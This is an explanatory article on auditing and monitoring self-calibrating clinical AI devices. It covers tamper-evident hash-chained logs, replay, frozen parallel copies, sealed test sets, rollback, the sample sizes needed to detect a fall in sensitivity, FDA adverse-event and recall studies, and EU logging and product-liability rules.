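A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the fingerprint is usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

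The log works as follows:

1. The device writes its first entry and calculates the entry's fingerprint.
2. It begins the second entry with that fingerprint, adds the new information, and calculates a fingerprint for the whole entry.
3. It repeats this for every later entry, so each fingerprint depends on everything before it.
4. To check the log, an auditor recalculates all the fingerprints from the beginning and compares them with the stored ones.

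A toy version shows the effect. Each entry records how far the intercept has fallen, in hundredths. The fingerprint is the last three digits of 31 times the previous fingerprint plus the new number, starting from zero. (A real hash function is far harder to fool.)

| Entry | Original number | Original fingerprint | Number after someone edits entry 2 | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
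| 1 | 20 | 020 | 20 | 020 |
| 2 | 45 | 665 | 40 | 660 |
| 3 | 75 | 690 | 75 | 535 |

If the forger changes only the 45, the auditor calculates 660 for the second entry but finds 665 stored there. A more careful forger would also replace the stored fingerprints, and the log would then pass every check the auditor could run on the device. But if a nurse had copied 690 into the paper register when the device made its third entry, the forged log's 535 wouldn't match. Comparing the log with the register also catches a forger who deletes the last few entries, which the auditor could otherwise miss because the shortened chain is still consistent.

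Somebody therefore has to keep the latest fingerprint off the device, in a place the forger can't reach. With SHA-256, the first 16 characters would be enough to stop almost any forger, and a nurse can read those out over the phone. The fingerprint can show only that the log has changed, so the auditor needs a full copy from an earlier visit to recover the original entries. A forger can still rewrite, undetected, anything the device has logged since someone last took a fingerprint away.

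European data protection law sometimes entitles patients to have their data erased, but removing an entry from the log breaks the chain. The device can avoid this by keeping patient data in separate files and putting only their fingerprints in the log. It should add a random number to each file before calculating the fingerprint, so that nobody can work out the contents by trying likely values. The clinic can then delete a file without changing the log.

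An intact chain can still contain false or incomplete information. If a nurse enters the wrong outcome, the log will preserve the mistake, and any change the software fails to record will be missing. The chain protects the order of the entries, but their times may be wrong because a device that never goes online can't correct its clock. The log also can't show that an update was right. On the invented ward, the patient's true risk could have been 30% even if every entry was accurate and the device followed every rule.

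### Replay and a parallel frozen copy

Replaying the patient's recorded readings helps to explain why the advice differed. The technician loads the logged version onto a separate computer, enters the readings, and checks that it reproduces the score of 17%. She then runs the same readings through the tested version, which gives 30%, and adds the logged changes one at a time to see how much each contributed. The ward alarm has only one logged change, but another device might also have adjusted its sensor and the patient's baseline.

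If the replayed score doesn't match the logged one, something changed that the device didn't record, such as part of the operating system. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so unless the log includes the starting number for those choices, a replay may give a different answer even though nothing is wrong.

The technician can also replay the update by running the device's updating rule on data from the same 1,000 patients and checking that it produces −0.75. A match would show that the device followed its rule, but not that the rule was a good one.

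Replay examines one patient at a time, after something has gone wrong. The device can also run a frozen copy of the tested version silently beside the adjusted one and count how often the two disagree on every patient, without knowing any outcomes. If the tested version would have sounded 60 alarms last month and the adjusted one sounded 35, somebody should find out why.

The patients on whom the versions disagree are also the most useful to follow up. On the invented ward, these are the patients with original scores between 20% and about 35%. Suppose their average risk is 26% according to the tested version and 14% according to the adjusted one. Outcomes for about 62 of them would usually be enough to tell which estimate is more accurate, and a ward with one such patient a day would collect that many in two months. Since no alarm sounded for these patients, the device's warnings can't have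 changed their outcomes, which avoids the feedback loop.

The drawback is that 62 patients would go without an alarm that the tested version would have given. Sounding the alarm whenever either score reaches 20%, as suggested earlier, would protect them but spoil the comparison. A ward with no evidence yet that the adjustment is right should probably do so anyway.

A frozen second copy of a simple risk model takes almost no computing power to run. A phone with barely enough memory for one language model couldn't run two at once, but it could run the frozen copy overnight on the day's saved cases.

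### Sealed tests

A sealed test set contains cases with confirmed outcomes that the device never learns from. The technician can bring it on an encrypted drive, run the test and take the drive away. As with the stored cases, a correct recalibration can fail this test if the disease rate has changed. The set is more useful for checking what recalibration shouldn't affect, such as how the model ranks patients, how it handles missing readings, and whether it still sounds an alarm in an obvious emergency.

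After five years, the cases in a test set may reflect older instruments and treatments, so a device that does well on them may do badly on current patients. Repeated use also makes the test set less reliable, because a maker who keeps changing a model until it passes has, in effect, fitted the model to the test.

The maker could replace a fifth of the cases each year and run the original frozen version on both the old and the new ones. Its answers on the old cases should never change, so any difference points to a fault in the device. If the frozen version does worse on the new cases, the patients or their treatment have probably changed.

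An auditor of an imaging model can extend an old test set by altering its images. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to choose realistic changes, such as poorer lighting, and measures their effect. In one audit, modest changes in brightness cut a skin-cancer model's sensitivity from 59% to 47%. An audit takes less than ten minutes on consumer hardware and costs under $0.50, so a technician could run one on every visit. But Kuhn and Buettner built the tool for use before deployment, and simulated lighting can't replace data from a clinic's own patients.

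### Rollback and collecting the evidence

If an audit finds a bad change, staff need a way to restore an earlier version. The device has to keep that version along with its fingerprint, and the rollback has to cover the intercept and anything else that changed, such as baselines and stored answers. Staff should also switch off self-calibration until someone finds the cause. Otherwise the device may recalibrate on the same data and repeat the change the following month.

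Rollback doesn't help patients who have already received bad advice, but staff can use the log to find them. On the invented ward, staff could list every patient since 1 August whose score the change had moved from above 20% to below it, and check on them.

All this evidence stays on the device until someone collects it. In the earlier example of 200 clinics and eight visits a week, the technician reaches each clinic about every 25 weeks. A USB drive can also carry malware from one clinic to the next. The technician should use a clean drive at each site, and the device should accept only files with the maker's digital signature, a code that nobody else can produce.

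Between visits, the device could display a QR code with the month's alarm counts, its current settings and the latest fingerprint. One code can hold nearly 3,000 bytes, which is plenty for this summary. A nurse could photograph the code and send it to the maker when her phone next has a signal, while the device stays offline.

### How long a decline can go unnoticed

An auditor can use the log to explain one patient's score, but needs outcomes from many patients to find out whether the device has become less accurate. At a hypothetical clinic with 50 events a year, the device's sensitivity has fallen from 85% when researchers tested it to 70%, so it now misses 30% of patients who have the event instead of 15%.

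The auditor wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if sensitivity is still 85%, and an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%. The standard formula for the number of events is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.70 × 0.30)) / (0.85 − 0.70)]² ≈ 42.1

In the normal distribution, the values 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The auditor therefore needs 43 events, and should conclude that sensitivity has fallen if the device missed 11 or more of them. At 50 events a year, this takes about ten months. By then the device will have missed about 13 patients, compared with six or seven at its original sensitivity. Smaller declines take much longer to detect. A fall from 85% to 80% would take about 342 events, or nearly seven years.

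Twenty such clinics with identical models have 1,000 events a year in total, so they would reach 43 in about 16 days. This is a strong practical reason to keep the models identical, although the auditor still has to collect the data from the clinics.

Once each device has recalibrated itself, the pooled result no longer describes any individual device. Suppose sensitivity has risen to 95% at ten clinics and fallen to 75% at the other ten. The pooled figure is still 85%, so the pooled test detects no change, even though the devices at ten clinics now miss a quarter of events. The auditor would have to test each device separately on its own 50 events a year.

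Parallel frozen copies partly solve this problem. Because they are the same on every device, the auditor can pool their results and quickly learn whether the tested version still suits the patients. If the devices have changed only their intercepts, the auditor can also apply one clinic's intercept to the logged scores from all twenty clinics. The result is only a guide, because that clinic's patients may differ from the others', which may be why its device changed.

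The 43-event calculation also assumes that the auditor tests only once and that the clinic learns about the patients the device missed. Testing after every event would produce more false alarms. The random follow-up suggested earlier would help the clinic find missed patients. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a paper on AI that reports scans without a radiologist, proposes a similar check, in which radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the AI labelled normal.

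Checking an earlier outcome can shorten the wait for audit results. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, Feng and colleagues suggest also checking how well it predicts survival at five days. This gives results 25 days sooner, but fewer patients die within five days than within 30, so a small clinic may gain little.

### What adverse-event reports and recalls reveal

Regulators see very little of this information. In the US, makers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter, accounted for 594 of them. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*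 (2025) counts more than 1,460 reports from 2015 to 2024, 7.8% of which involved injuries.

None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and about a third had no date. If 200 devices had each been adjusting themselves, an investigator with no place or date couldn't work out which version was involved.

The reports are also unreliable about causes. Two of the 943 reports described deaths, both of glucose meter users, but neither gave a reason to blame the meter. In another case, a heart-scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment, but the maker traced the mistake to a human analyst.

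Poor calibration may never produce a report. It shows up only across many patients, and Babic and colleagues point out that each report deals with a single case. Reports are even less likely when a device calibrates itself, because lowering a score as its designers intended isn't a malfunction in the ordinary sense.

Even a large rise in reports can be hard to interpret. The TruDi Navigation System guides surgeons during sinus operations. Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), which uses Reuters' figures, says the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the maker added AI in 2021. Afterwards, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. The later period was longer than the roughly three years the device had been on sale before the change, but the number of operations matters more,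 and these figures don't include it.

Two stroke patients have sued, alleging that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the device's current owner says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. The maker, not the device itself, made this change, but a record of what the software displayed during each operation would be useful in disputes like this one.

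Recalls are firmer evidence, because a recall means someone has identified a problem worth correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 AI devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA clearance, roughly double the usual rate for devices cleared the same way. Twenty had been unresolved for more than three years. The count leaves out software updates that makers didn't label as recalls, so it would also omit a device that changed its own settings and later changed them back.

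Adverse-event reports don't reliably identify the devices that makers later recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled, typically about 15 months after authorisation. For 22 of the 43, they found no matching report in MAUDE or safety notice in 18 European countries. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* similarly found no adverse-event reports for 26 of 40 recalled devices. Three-quarters of the recalls in that study were for software problems.

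The two recall studies differ on how much early testing helps. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren and colleagues found a weaker link, estimating that devices with missing information about clinical studies had a 39% higher rate of recall, with a plausible range from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. If untested devices fail more often, self-calibration is a concern, because every new version starts without a clinical study of its own.

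Investigators outside the US often have even less information. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 regulators' databases and found that most don't mark which devices use AI. The UK's public register doesn't give device names. Where the researchers could trace a product's history, they still found it hard to judge whether evidence from an earlier version applied to the current one.

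Auditors can find much more when they have a record of the advice. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study of a language-model assistant in 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. Adverse-event reports alone would probably have missed most of those 115 cases. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure, so bad advice in the records doesn't always mean that patients were harmed.

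In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World* (2025), the FDA asked makers, hospitals and others for practical ways to measure AI devices in everyday use and detect drift. In Compliance's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the topics included what should trigger an investigation, and that comments closed on 1 December. The request created no new duties, but the agency already requires monitoring for some products. When it authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, it required a plan for managing performance after sale, according to Paulsen's slides.

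### Logging and monitoring duties in Europe

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications. Articles 19 and 26 require makers and hospitals, respectively, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 72 requires makers to collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use.

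None of these articles requires a hash chain or a copy off the device. The six-month minimum is also very short for an offline clinic. If the technician comes every 25 weeks and the device deletes log entries after six months, the oldest entries would be deleted about a week after the visit is due, so a longer delay could lose some of them. A patient might also not make a claim until years later. A sensible maker would keep the log for the life of the device and collect a copy at every visit.

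The EU has postponed these duties until August 2028 for most AI medical devices, but the Medical Device Regulation already requires makers to monitor their devices. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology, explains that Article 83 requires makers to gather data on quality, performance and safety "actively and systematically". A maker who leaves a sealed device in a clinic and waits for complaints would struggle to meet that standard.

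### Who answers for a local change

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will make it harder for makers to avoid liability for harm caused by what a device has learned. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must prove that the device was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

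Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider how its ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. Makers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software within the maker's control, which its preamble says includes machine-learning algorithms. Lawyers may still argue about how much control a maker has over a sealed device in a clinic it rarely visits.

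Under the preamble, a product also counts as newly put into service when continuous learning changes it substantially. A device sold in 2025 that changes itself substantially in 2027 could therefore come under the new rules, although no court has yet ruled on this.

Logs matter in these cases because a court can order a maker to disclose evidence. If the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. A maker with no log to disclose could therefore be in a worse position than one whose log contains evidence against it.

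Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it into service takes on the maker's liability. This could apply to a hospital that retrains a model on its own patients' data without the maker's consent. A hospital can also be liable for negligence under national law, for example if it ignores a warning that the device has reached its calibration limit.

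Clinicians' liability mostly falls under ordinary negligence law. It would be hard to blame a nurse for trusting a score of 17% if nobody had told her the device had changed, but easier if she relied on the score while the patient was visibly struggling to breathe.

The US has no equivalent directive, and patients there rely mainly on state law. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a clinical review, warns that local retraining and updates outside an authorised change control plan may alter who is liable, and notes that authorisation doesn't rule out a negligence claim. It advises hospitals to decide in advance who reviews alerts, how long to keep audit records and who investigates incidents.

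Feng and colleagues expect hospitals to make local adjustments and makers to handle larger updates. They would have an independent body do the monitoring, because makers have a conflict of interest when they judge their own products. Self-calibration complicates this arrangement because the device makes the local adjustments itself, possibly without anyone at the hospital knowing. The purchase contract should therefore name the person who receives the device's records and can order a rollback.

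In the invented ward case, liability would depend largely on who allowed the intercept to fall by 0.75. If the maker had set a limit of 1, the device was working as designed and the patient would most naturally bring a claim against the maker. If the maker had set a limit of 0.5 and a hospital engineer had raised it, the hospital would bear much more of the responsibility. If the device kept no record of changes to the limit, the patient's lawyers might not be able to tell which had happened.
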